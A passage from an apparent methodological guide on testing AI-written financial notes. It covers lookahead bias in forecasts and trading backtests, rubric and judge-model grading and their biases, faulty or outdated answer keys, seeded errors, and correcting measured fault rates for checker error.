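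A second version of the test moves the knowledge limit up to the date of the forecast, so the model may use what it knows about conditions in 2005 but not what came later. A difference between the real and fake dates can then also come from *context bias*, the advantage of knowing a period in detail. A model may have read thousands of articles about the economy in May 2005 but none about the economy next month. Its record on old dates would then overstate how well it can forecast the future, even if it used no later information.

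All three models failed this version too. In one answer dated August 2008, Qwen3 based its inflation forecast partly on a sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

Failing a fake-date test doesn't prove lookahead bias, because a model might respond to the date itself. The researchers tried other future dates, up to 2035, and the forecasts usually varied much less among these dates than between the real and fake dates. Exceptions included some of Qwen3's forecasts for growth and inflation. Passing doesn't prove that a model is free of bias either, because hindsight could affect both forecasts equally.

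The method would suit market commentary. A tester could take a real company's release from 2019, move every date forward by eleven years, change the company's name, and ask the model for a note on both the original and the altered release. If "will certainly beat" appears mainly in notes on the original, the model is probably using its memory of what happened.

### Trading results before and after the cutoff

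In a simulation of past trading, a language model can make large profits if its training data covers what happened next. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents, which are programs that use a language model to read prices and news and decide what to buy or sell. All five ran on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The paper compared two six-month periods in which the market rose by similar amounts, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024.

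After the cutoff, the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower. These are relative falls, so a 40% return would drop to between 11% and 20%.

Three further experiments point to memory as a cause:

- GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 answered 2,000 questions about market events from January 2022 to June 2023. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on share prices to 93% on how shares reacted to events.
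- When the researchers altered or removed the news, prices and company data given to the agents, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same.
- Two small models received extra training on market data from 2020 to 2022. Their accuracy on part of that period rose from 52% to 72% and from 55% to 77%, while their accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

The extra training is the most direct evidence, because the researchers controlled what the models learned. The results from altered inputs are less conclusive. An unchanged prediction doesn't have to come from memory, since a sensible trader might also stick to a decision after losing one piece of news.

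Li and colleagues go too far when they write that returns collapse to "a statistical zero". In their results for July 2024 to June 2025, after the cutoff, the agent TradingAgents did better than buying and holding on all six assets tested, including Nvidia, where it made 59% against 28%. The comparison of 2021 with 2024 also covers only two periods, and markets that rise by the same amount can still differ in ways that matter to a trader. Running an ordinary trading rule without a language model in both periods would have shown how much of the fall had nothing to do with memory. The results are good evidence that tests on old data exaggerate an agent's skill, but they don't show that the agents have no skill.

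In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury, a finance professor at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a similar fall in a student project that "predicted" Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly, then failed just past the model's cutoff. Sury argues that scoring the tone of an old earnings call is safer than predicting returns, because the model can work mainly from the call's text. Hindsight may still affect the score, especially for large companies, since the model may have been trained on later articles about whether the managers were right. By the same reasoning, old releases are reasonable material for testing whether a model copies figures correctly, but poor for testing its forecasts.

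The safest test of forecasting uses events from after the model's release. Eliseev and Seleznev prefer the release date to the stated cutoff, which they consider too vague. Waiting for new events is slow. In their study of Spanish shares, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk got only ten rounds of forecasts in ten months. A tester who uses old dates to save time should turn off web search, or the model may look up the answer.

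## Grading whole pieces with rubrics and judge models

Here is a second note on Norwick's quarter, also dated 28 October 2026:

> Revenue rose $24 million (6.2%) from a year earlier to $412 million. Priya Raman took over as chief executive on 1 August.

The figures match the release, the facts are current and the wording is no stronger than the evidence, so the note would pass every check described so far. But a client would probably conclude that Norwick had a good quarter, when the operating margin fell from 9.8% to 9.1% and operating profit slipped. Checking each claim separately can't catch this, because the note contains no claim about the margin.

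A note can also mislead through emphasis. "Revenue rose 6.2% and the margin was 9.1%" gives the right margin but omits that it fell. Or it can include a conclusion the facts don't support, such as "Norwick is in better shape than a year ago", which fits the revenue but not the profit.

A grader therefore needs a list of what a good note should contain, but good analysts will disagree about that list. One might lead with revenue, since operating profit fell by only about $0.5 million and rounding could account for most of that. Another might lead with the margin, because a company that sells 6% more and earns slightly less has a problem with costs. Since both notes would be sound, the list should contain the facts that both analysts would report and not require a particular verdict on the quarter.

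### One rubric, three ways to grade

Suppose the broker uses a rubric of five criteria, weighted by how much harm a failure could do. The table applies it to the original Norwick note, the selective note above and a more careful one: "Revenue rose 6.2% to $412 million, but the operating margin fell to 9.1% from 9.8%. The release gives no figure for free cash flow."

| Rubric point | Weight | Original note | Selective note | Careful note |
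|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that revenue rose to $412 million | 2 | Met | Met | Met |
| Reports that the operating margin fell to 9.1% | 3 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Contains no figure without a source | 3 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Names no one in a post they did not hold on that date | 1 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Makes no forecast that the release does not support | 1 | Not met | Met | Met |
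| **Grade if all points are required** | | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| **Grade with weighted points** | | 20% | 70% | 100% |

Requiring a note to pass every point is easy to explain and defend, but it gives the first two notes the same grade, even though one fails four points and the other fails only one.

Weighted points separate those two notes but create other problems. If the careful note also contained the invented $57 million, it would score 70%, the same as the selective note. A broker who published every note that scored above 65% would then send the invented figure to clients. A blank page would score 50%, because the last three points are prohibitions, and a blank page violates none of them.

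The broker can solve both problems by turning those three points into a gate. A note that breaks any of them scores zero, and other notes earn marks only for what they report. The original note and the blank page then get 0%, the selective note 40% and the careful note 100%. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents that do financial work on a computer, uses such a gate. An agent that takes its figures from the wrong filing or period automatically scores zero. Agents that pass can earn, for example, up to 50 marks for using only permitted sources and up to 50 for accurate figures.

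The third method is to show a judge two notes and ask which is better. A competent judge would prefer the careful note to the selective one, and the selective one to the original. This method needs no agreement on weights, and it suits a broker who is choosing between two models or two prompts. But it sets no minimum standard, so the original note would win against anything worse. It also takes a lot of work, because ten models make 45 pairs for every question, or 90 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

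### How an all-points rule makes a headline

The British firm Saturn used the strictest of these rules in a study of financial advice for consumers. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested 18 AI models on 121 questions on topics such as pensions, tax, debt and savings, and found mistakes 57% of the time. Saturn ran each question five times and assessed more than 10,000 answers, according to Randall (2026) in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. On average 43% of answers passed, across 17 models, because Saturn left out one that its maker had retired.

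Randall also gives the main causes of failure. The last column shows how common each fault was among all answers, calculated as its share multiplied by 57%.

| Cause | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way no other category covers | 37.1% | 21% |
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3% |
| Outdated guidance | 2.3% | 1% |

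Other causes make up the remaining 36% of failures. More than half of the failures were therefore answers that left something out. If Saturn recorded one cause for each failure, a grader who did not penalize omissions would have passed about 75% of the answers instead of 43%.

An all-points rule also lowers the pass rate as the number of points grows, just as it did for whole tables of figures. A model that gets each of five points right 84% of the time will pass only about 42% of the time if its errors are independent. This probably explains part of the gap between easy and hard questions. The hard questions combined several tax rules with precise figures, and only 12% of answers passed. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) adds that some models failed 99% of them. Even the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge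 and needed no calculation, had a pass rate of only 54%, which suggests that the list of required points was demanding.

A strict rule makes sense for advice, because someone who learns about a tax allowance but not its deadline can lose the whole benefit. But most readers would take the headline "inaccurate 57% of the time" to mean that the models said something false in most of their answers, which Saturn's own breakdown doesn't support. Publishing both the pass rate and the average share of required points that answers met would help.

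Saturn also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, which compete with free chatbots for clients. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but Saturn chose the questions, the required points and the pass rule.

The results are also becoming outdated. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time, and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed 18%. Newer versions of both are on Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, which ranks AI agents on financial analysts' tasks. As of 19 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.85% and Claude Haiku 5.5 65.37%. These scores can't be compared with Saturn's, because the tasks are different and the agents have research tools, but they suggest that the smallest models may no longer be so far behind.

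The causes of failure are more useful to a broker than the headline result. Checks on figures and dates might have caught the invented rules and the outdated guidance, but they would have missed most of the omissions.

### Instructing a judge model

A person can apply a rubric to three notes in a few minutes. Checking five points in each of the 1,600 notes in the earlier test plan requires 8,000 verdicts, so most testers would give that work to a judge model.

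The prompt should contain the release, the note and its date, one rubric point, and the permitted answers. For the margin, the instruction might be: "Does the note report that the operating margin fell to 9.1%? Quote the relevant words, then answer 'met' or 'not met'. Ignore length and style." The quotation lets a person check the verdict quickly. The prompt should not reveal which model wrote the note.

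The rubric already contains the answer to that question, so the judge only has to find it in the note. The point about forecasts is harder to grade, because the judge has to read the release and decide what it supports. RAND, the US research organisation, notes that judge models are especially likely to disagree with experts in specialised fields. A tester should therefore put as much of the answer as possible into the rubric.

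Small changes to the prompt can also change the scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric grading, lists experiments in which reordering the rubric points or slightly rewording them had this effect. The tester should settle the wording before grading starts and use the same wording for every model.

Cost is rarely a problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports costs of $0.31 per 1,000 verdicts with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $7.28 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. If rubric verdicts cost about the same, the 8,000 verdicts would cost between $2.50 and $58.

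### Judges that punish careful wording

Judge models may give a note lower marks for the careful wording that earlier checks encourage. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to answers without changing their content. Each judge model received a factual question, the correct answer and the answer to be marked, so the added words should not have affected the mark.

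The table gives the share of correct answers that each judge accepted, for 844 answers written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Plain | With words of certainty | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o rejected about 7% of the correct answers when they were stated plainly and 26% when they contained a hedge. Four of the five judges also accepted fewer answers when they contained words of certainty, though the difference was tiny for Llama-3-70B. Most of these judges accepted plain statements at the highest rate, and readers also take such statements as the most certain.

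Human graders were about equally accurate when judging plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%), though this comparison used only 100 questions.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers cut its win rate to 22.8%. A broker who used such a judge to choose between two prompts might well discard the one that produced more honest notes.

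All five judges are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. A tester can find out by taking notes that meet a rubric point, changing "revenue rose 6.2%" to "revenue appears to have risen 6.2%", and having the judge mark both versions. The second is worse writing, but it still reports the rise, so the mark for that point should stay the same. (Scoring how certain a sentence sounds is a separate job, and it needs its own prompt.)

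### Order, length and tone

Lukassen and colleagues ran nine established tests of bias, and three of their own, on five judge models from 2026 and two from 2024. None of the tests covers hedging. In each test, the judge compares two answers, one of which is known to be better. The researchers then change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and ask the judge again.

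A judge may also change its verdict by chance, so the researchers sent each original prompt twice. They measured bias as the share of verdicts that changed after the alteration minus the share that changed when the prompt was repeated. If swapping two notes changes 12 verdicts in 100 and repeating the prompt changes 4, the bias is 8 percentage points.

The best-known weakness of judge models used to be their sensitivity to the order in which they saw the answers. The two judges from 2024 scored 21 and 37 on this measure, but none of the five from 2026 scored above 6. Asking in both orders is still an easy precaution.

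GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five newer judges penalized padding, so adding filler to the better answer often made it lose. This could hurt the careful Norwick note, whose last sentence reports only that the release has no cash flow figure. A judge may treat that sentence as padding unless the rubric asks for it.

The newer judges were still sensitive to tone, and often stopped choosing the better answer when a rewrite made it sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. They also often stopped choosing answers that had been given an invented citation, which may be good judgment more than bias. The effect of tone is also hard to interpret, because the emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that in some cases the rewrite had made the answer worse.

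The study focuses on a newer and cheaper kind of judge, the *typed decision model*, which gives a probability for each permitted answer without writing text. The 2026 judges that write text cost a median of 37 times as much. The eight typed decision models were almost as accurate, but all eight were biased by the order of the pieces they compared. A broker could use one for a first pass, provided the broker runs each pair in both orders.

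### Judges that favour their own work

Many firms will be tempted to use the same model to write the notes and grade them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models doing this with rubric points that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or a piece of code passes a test. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed outputs that had failed a point, then divided its rate for its own outputs by its rate for unrelated models' outputs. A fair judge would have a ratio of 1.

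On the code tests, most judges had a ratio clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20, although 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right. On simple writing instructions, the bias was much weaker and statistically clear for only two judges.

A model that misunderstood a task when writing the code is likely to misunderstand it again when judging, which can explain this even if the model isn't favoring its own work. The same could happen with Norwick, where a model that reads 9.8% from the wrong column may do so again when judging and pass its own note.

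The bias also appears when the rubric requires judgement. On a set of medical conversations, it moved models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. It was stronger for criteria that penalise a fault than for criteria that reward something good. Three of the five criteria for Norwick forbid a fault, so those three are better left to the checks on figures and dates wherever possible.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar pattern among eight judges that ranked answers to medical questions without knowing who wrote them. The judges placed their own answers higher than other judges did, and a rubric only reduced the gap from 1.26 positions to 1.22.

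According to Pombal and colleagues, judges favoured their own output more when comparing two texts than when marking rubric points. A majority vote of five judges from different makers reduced this bias but did not remove it. Panels are less good at catching mistakes that their members share, so a large panel can seem more reliable than it is. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence from more than 350 models that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies.

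The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the model that wrote the note. Evaluators can also use the judge's error rate to correct the total score, but measuring that rate requires a sample graded by people.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even a perfect judge will fail a correct note if the rubric is wrong. The clearest recent case is *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from the identically named test of computer-using agents above. The benchmark consists of 220 investment research questions for AI systems. Former analysts and bankers wrote the answer keys, which contain 11,543 rubric points in total. Three judge models vote on each point, and a system's score is the average share of points it meets. The researchers work at Samaya, whose own system came first with 56.0%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 49.2%.

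A former hedge fund analyst who writes the newsletter The Agentic Analyst and competes with Samaya then audited the keys. The analyst read all 220 questions and keys by hand and rechecked them with several language models. By the analyst's count, 163 keys (74%) contained a fault, and 75 of those were bad enough to fail a correct answer.

| Question | Fault in the key |
|---|---|
| Market shares of cash machine makers | The shares imply revenue of about $15 billion for two companies, but the key also gives their actual revenue as $2.6 billion each |
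| Simon Property Group's debt in the latest reported quarter, asked on 9 October 2025 | All 64 points use the quarter that ended on 31 March |
| Molson Coors' sales volume by brand and region | 52 of the 53 essential data points use revenue instead of volume |
| The top 10 listed quantum computing companies | Ten of 11 points require one fixed list, though the question doesn't define "top" |
| Norwegian Cruise Line's debt | 191 of 199 points copy one analyst's model, including its assumptions |

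The first two errors, a figure that contradicts its source and a fact from the wrong date, are faults that the tests in earlier sections look for in models' output. The cash machine shares might refer to numbers of machines instead of revenue, but then the key should specify that. The key's Simon figures are out of date, though by one quarter rather than the two given in the audit, because the latest quarter had ended only nine days earlier, on 30 September, and companies take weeks to report.

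Another pair of questions shows how much the score depends on who wrote the key. Both ask how the payments company Marqeta makes money, and they are dated three days apart. One key has 8 points and the other has 44, 30 of which come from a table of past results that neither question asks for. The same system scored 12 points higher on one question than on the other.

#### Checking the audit

A competitor has an obvious motive to find faults, so the audit's ratings were checked in a blind test. The test mixed 20 keys rated sound in the audit with 73 rated bad enough to fail a correct answer. For each key, one AI agent argued that it was faulty, a second defended it and a third decided. The procedure was run once with GPT-5.6 Sol and once with Claude Opus 5.

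Both models flagged a problem in 67 of the 73 suspect keys, compared with 5 of the 20 sound ones, which is good evidence that the audit identified real faults. The models agreed much less about how serious the faults were. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 54 of the 73 keys as faulty enough to fail a correct answer, while Claude Opus 5 classified 29 that way. A third model, given both verdicts, put 39 of the 72 keys it completed in that category.

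Those counts suggest that between 13% and 25% of the benchmark's answer keys would mark a correct answer wrong, while the audit's own figure is 34%. When the author repeated 20 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict on only 11, about the number expected by chance, so its count deserves less weight. Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict on 19.

The headline figure of 74% is less secure. It includes about 90 keys with milder faults, and the blind test did not cover them.

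The audit also reports that all eleven systems on the leaderboard scored lower in the categories where more keys were faulty. This is weak evidence that faulty keys caused the low scores, because there are only six categories and the type of question could explain both problems. Open-ended questions, such as those that ask for a list of promising companies, are hard to answer and hard to write keys for.

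#### What the scores can still show

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts could give different but equally valid answers to some questions. They argue that this evens out over many unrelated points. The argument works for scattered disagreements, but many points in these keys are closely related. An analyst who built a different but reasonable model of Norwegian Cruise Line's debt would lose most of the 191 points at once.

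Errors in the keys may also affect some systems more than others. Samaya kept about 4,300 more questions, written in the same way, for its own development. If it used them to improve its system, that system may have become better at predicting what Samaya's analysts put in their keys, which is a different skill from investment research.

The paper also states that every system received the date of the question and an instruction to research as of that date. But according to the audit, the published code tells models to answer as if it were 1 March 2026, even for questions from 2024, and gives them live web access. One of those questions asks how markets might react to each possible result of the 2024 US presidential election, which is a much easier task for a model that can look up the result.

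Some answer keys are more reliable. The same author found errors in 2.2% of the answers in FinRetrieval, where each question asks for a figure from company data, and problems in 12% of the public questions in BigFinanceBench, which requires longer calculations. Keys seem more likely to be wrong when the questions need more judgement. A broker should therefore have a second analyst answer each test question without seeing the key, and look into every disagreement before grading any model.

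### When a correct key goes out of date

An answer key can also become wrong as facts change. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five popular sets of factual questions published between 2017 and 2023. In one set, the key still lists China as the world's most populous country, although India has since overtaken it, so a model that correctly answers "India" loses a mark.

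The researchers picked out the questions whose answers can change over time and searched the web for the current answers. By July 2025, the current answer no longer matched the answer key for 24% to 64% of these questions, depending on the question set. They tested eight models and counted how often each gave the current answer and was marked wrong for it. The rate was 17% to 24% for GPT-4o mini and 9% to 15% for the older Llama-2-7B. The newer model therefore lost more marks for being up to date, which makes progress look smaller than it is.

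The exact percentages are doubtful. The search process found the right answer in about 90% of the cases people checked, so some of the mismatches must be search errors. The 64% comes from a set of yes-or-no questions, and it is hard to believe that nearly two thirds of those answers have reversed since 2019. GPT-4o mini also extracted many of the "current" answers from the search results, so its answers may have matched its own extraction errors when the researchers tested it. And most of the eight models are small ones from 2023 and 2024. Whatever the exact rate, any answer key with changeable facts and no dates will eventually mark correct answers wrong.

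Old source documents make the problem worse. One of the five sets supplies a passage with each question, and when Qwen2.5-7B was given that passage, its answers moved away from current facts and towards the outdated answer key. Grading against that key marks a model wrong if it corrects the outdated passage instead of repeating it.

For Norwick, a rubric written in July 2026 might have included the point "Names Dana Holt as chief executive". From 1 August, it would have failed every note that correctly named Priya Raman. Giving each changeable point an as-of date fixes this if the grader skips any point whose date doesn't match the note's. A point such as "Names the chief executive on the date of the note" works even better if the grader looks up the name in a dated record each time.

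## How often the checks are wrong, and how to act on their results

If a checker flags the careful Norwick note, either the note has a fault that everybody overlooked or the checker is wrong. To find out which is more likely, the tester has to run the checker on notes whose faults are already known. These can be real outputs that people have labelled, or sound notes to which the tester has deliberately added a mistake.

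### Labelling a sample by hand

The sample should be random and include notes that the checker passed. A team that reads only flagged notes can count false alarms but not the errors the checker missed. Two people should label each note separately, without seeing the checker's result, and then settle any disagreements.

When faults are rare, labellers can agree on most notes without agreeing about the faulty ones. Suppose two analysts each mark 5 of 100 notes as faulty, and both pick the same 2. They agree on 94 notes, but two people who marked 5 notes at random would agree on 90.5 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

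(0.940 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

*K-FinHallu* (2026), a set of Korean financial dialogues for testing detectors, uses a different measure, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and would give 0.93 here. Because the two measures can differ this much, the tester should also publish the counts. In this example, at least one analyst flagged 8 notes, and both flagged 2 of them.

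Raters usually agree less as the labels get finer. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), which checks an AI-written autobiography against records of the person's life, two further raters matched the original verified-or-not labels 95.0% and 98.3% of the time. When the labels had four categories, kappa was only 0.387 and 0.573. A broker can therefore trust a checker's measured error rate for "faulty or not" more than separate rates for each type of fault.

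### Seeding errors

If 5% of notes are faulty, a random sample of 200 contains about ten faulty ones, too few to measure how many the checker misses. *Seeded errors* solve this. The tester copies a sound note, puts one known mistake into the copy, and keeps the untouched original as a control. The careful Norwick note could produce these copies:

| Seeded error | Text after the change |
|---|---|
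| Value off by 0.5% | "Revenue rose 6.2% to $414 million" |
| Value off by 5% | "Revenue rose 6.2% to $433 million" |
| Wrong unit | "Revenue rose 6.2% to $412 billion" |
| Right figures, wrong years | "The operating margin rose to 9.8% from 9.1%" |
| Invented figure | "Free cash flow was $57 million" |
| Outdated name | "Under chief executive Dana Holt, revenue rose 6.2%" |
| Unsupported certainty | "The margin will certainly recover" |

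Small errors are harder to find than large ones. The detector built by Guo and colleagues did worst on percentages that were off by 0.3 points or less and on amounts of money within 2% of the right value.

A seeded error can make other claims in the note wrong. Changing revenue to $433 million also makes the 6.2% wrong, so a checker might flag the growth rate and miss the revenue error. The tester should record which claim the checker flagged, not just whether it flagged the note.

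Errors that a program inserts by fixed rules are easy to reproduce. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a program that inserted 346 of them into material drawn from US company filings. Such errors also resemble many real mistakes in finance, which are often mechanical, such as a shifted table column or millions written as billions. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) argues that sets of errors written by language models contain too few of these mechanical mistakes. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on papers written by AI agents, treats real numbers attached to the wrong thing as the errors that matter most, so Norwick's 9.8% margin belongs in any set of seeded errors.

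Language models are more useful for seeding errors of meaning, such as an invented cause, but someone has to check the errors they write. About a tenth of the "hallucinations" that a model wrote for Chen and colleagues turned out to be sound answers. For *K-FinHallu*, two models wrote the test errors so that a detector could not rely on learning one model's patterns, and people reviewed every error.

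Even good seeded errors are artificial. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for hallucination detectors, distinguishes errors that models make in normal use, errors that testers provoke with difficult conditions, and errors that testers write themselves. It warns that detectors that do well on errors written by testers may not do as well on errors from normal use. A tester should therefore report recall (the share of faulty items found, or one minus the false negative rate) separately for seeded errors and for the hand-labelled sample.

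### FinVerBench and the models that flagged everything

*FinVerBench* seeds company accounts with errors. Panda took the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 S&P 500 companies from their tagged annual reports. Each unaltered set of accounts served as a control, and Panda made up to 46 copies of it with one error in each.

| Category | What the error breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
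| Arithmetic | Items no longer add up to their total | Inventory changes but total current assets do not |
| Cross-statement | Two statements disagree | Closing cash differs between the cash flow statement and the balance sheet |
| Year-over-year | Two years disagree | Last year's closing balance differs from this year's opening balance |
| Magnitude | One visible figure is off by a set amount | A figure is 2% too high |

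To make an error, a program picks a figure *v* and replaces it with *v* ± |*v*| × *m*/100, choosing plus or minus at random. The percentage *m* is 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20, although the largest errors slightly exceed 20%. At 0.5%, for example, $532 million might become $534.66 million.

The full set has 1,985 items, of which only 43 are clean, so a program that flagged everything would be 97.8% accurate. For the language models, Panda used all 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 faulty ones. The prompt told each model to work through a list of accounting relationships and then decide whether the accounts contained an error. Fourteen runs were complete:

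| Model | Errors found | Clean accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5, and GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts. On recall alone, eight of those nine would have tied with Claude Sonnet 4, although seven of them gave the same answer every time.

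In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 had found a real gap between figures but misread the cause. For example, Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory added up to $18.2 billion, while its total current assets were $35.0 billion. The simplified accounts left out the items that made up the difference.

The prompt is partly to blame, because its checklist included a test of whether cash, receivables and inventory equal total current assets, which they don't for most companies. Panda published a corrected prompt with a warning about missing items but did not test it on the models. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean set of accounts under two other prompts, so the checklist doesn't fully explain that model's results. The results show how badly a checker can perform with a plausible prompt, but they are poor evidence about which model is best. Newer models have also replaced most of the 14 tested.

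Claude Sonnet 4's perfect recall was also partly an artefact of how the figures were altered. A figure of $534.66 million stands out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions, and some of the model's explanations mentioned the odd decimals. When Panda rounded the altered figures as in a real report, recall fell to 79.0% (49 of 62), still with no false alarms. A broker who seeds errors should therefore check that the edited copies look like the originals. Making a few harmless edits to the controls, such as changing "rose" to "increased", also helps in case the checker reacts to signs of editing.

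#### Errors that nobody could see

In 119 of the faulty items, the program had changed a figure that was missing from the accounts shown to the model. The model therefore saw the same text as in the clean version, and "no error" was the right answer. Counting that answer as a miss would penalise careful models and reward those that flag everything. With the three such items in the models' sample included, a perfect checker would have found 62 of 65 errors (95.4%), while a model that always answered "error" would have scored 100%. Panda relabelled these items as "not enough information" and left them out of the scores.

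Some visible errors may be just as hard to detect. If a company's accounts omit $16.8 billion of current assets, as Cisco's did, nobody can tell from the total that inventory is 2% too high. Such errors could explain part of the fall to 79.0%. For each seeded error, the tester should write down which evidence in the source pack contradicts it. If none does, the tester should leave the item out of the score, unless it is an invented figure or unsupported forecast, which are faults because they lack evidence.

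### What a 13% false positive rate means in practice

The detector of invented currency amounts described earlier had a recall of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 13%. Suppose a broker runs it on 1,000 notes, 50 of which contain an invented figure:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with an invented figure | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Sound notes | 124 | 826 | 950 |
| **Total** | **173** | **827** | **1,000** |

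Only 49 of the 173 flags, or 28%, are right. The detector is still useful because the broker can publish the 827 notes it passed with little risk of an invented amount. Checking the 173 flagged notes would take an editor almost nine hours at three minutes each.

The share of correct flags falls further when faults are rarer. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector checked 1,161 real reviews of scientific papers, 20 of which contained a false statement about the paper. It found all 20, but its false positive rate was 22.1%, so it must also have flagged about 252 sound reviews. Roughly one flag in 14 was therefore correct.

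*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that look for fabricated references in research papers. If 2% of references are faulty, one in every six to ten references flagged by the best independent tools would actually be faulty, compared with fewer than one in 35 for the worst. The tools are ranked by recall (the share of faulty references they flag) divided by false positive rate (the share of sound references they flag). Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 48% of the faulty references, but its flags would be the most reliable because it flagged only 5% of the sound ones.

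### Recovering the true fault rate

A manager who sees 173 flags might report that 17.3% of notes contain invented figures. The flagged rate mixes true and false alarms:

flagged rate = fault rate × recall + (1 − fault rate) × false positive rate

Solving this for the fault rate gives

fault rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the 1,000 notes, this is (0.173 − 0.13) / (0.989 − 0.13) = 0.05, or 5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula in this form, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease.

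The 5% fault rate is imprecise because the 13% false positive rate comes from only seven false alarms, which implies just 54 sound summaries. The true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. At 6.4%, the same 173 flags would imply a fault rate of about 12%. Above 17.3%, the formula gives a negative fault rate, which means false alarms alone could account for every flag.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

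[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ ] / (*r* − *f*)²

where *p* is the flagged rate among *n* notes, *f* is the false positive rate measured on *m*₀ sound notes, and *r* is the recall measured on *m*₁ faulty ones. In the example, the middle term accounts for over 90% of the total. Labelling more sound notes would therefore help much more than seeding more errors.

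An even simpler option may be to label a random sample of notes by hand and count the faulty ones. With 200 notes, this would estimate a 5% fault rate to within about 3 percentage points. Using the same 200 labels to measure the checker's error rates, and then correcting its flags on an unlimited number of notes, would give a margin of about 5 points. At a fault rate this low, the correction is better only if the checker's false positive rate is below roughly 5%. Lee and colleagues compared seven judge models with human votes on chatbot answers and found that none was accurate enough to beat direct counting, though one was on an easier test. With a checker like this one, a broker should use the flags to find faulty notes and a random hand-checked sample to estimate the fault rate.

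### When the error rates do not carry over

The formula works even if the fault rate changes from month to month, as long as recall and the false positive rate stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption and applies GPT-5.4's error rates, measured on 164 hand-labelled pairs of review comments, to 65,704 pairs.

The assumption can fail when a different model writes the text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. The 95% interval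 ran from 19 to 49 points behind, which wrongly ruled out a lead for Gemma.

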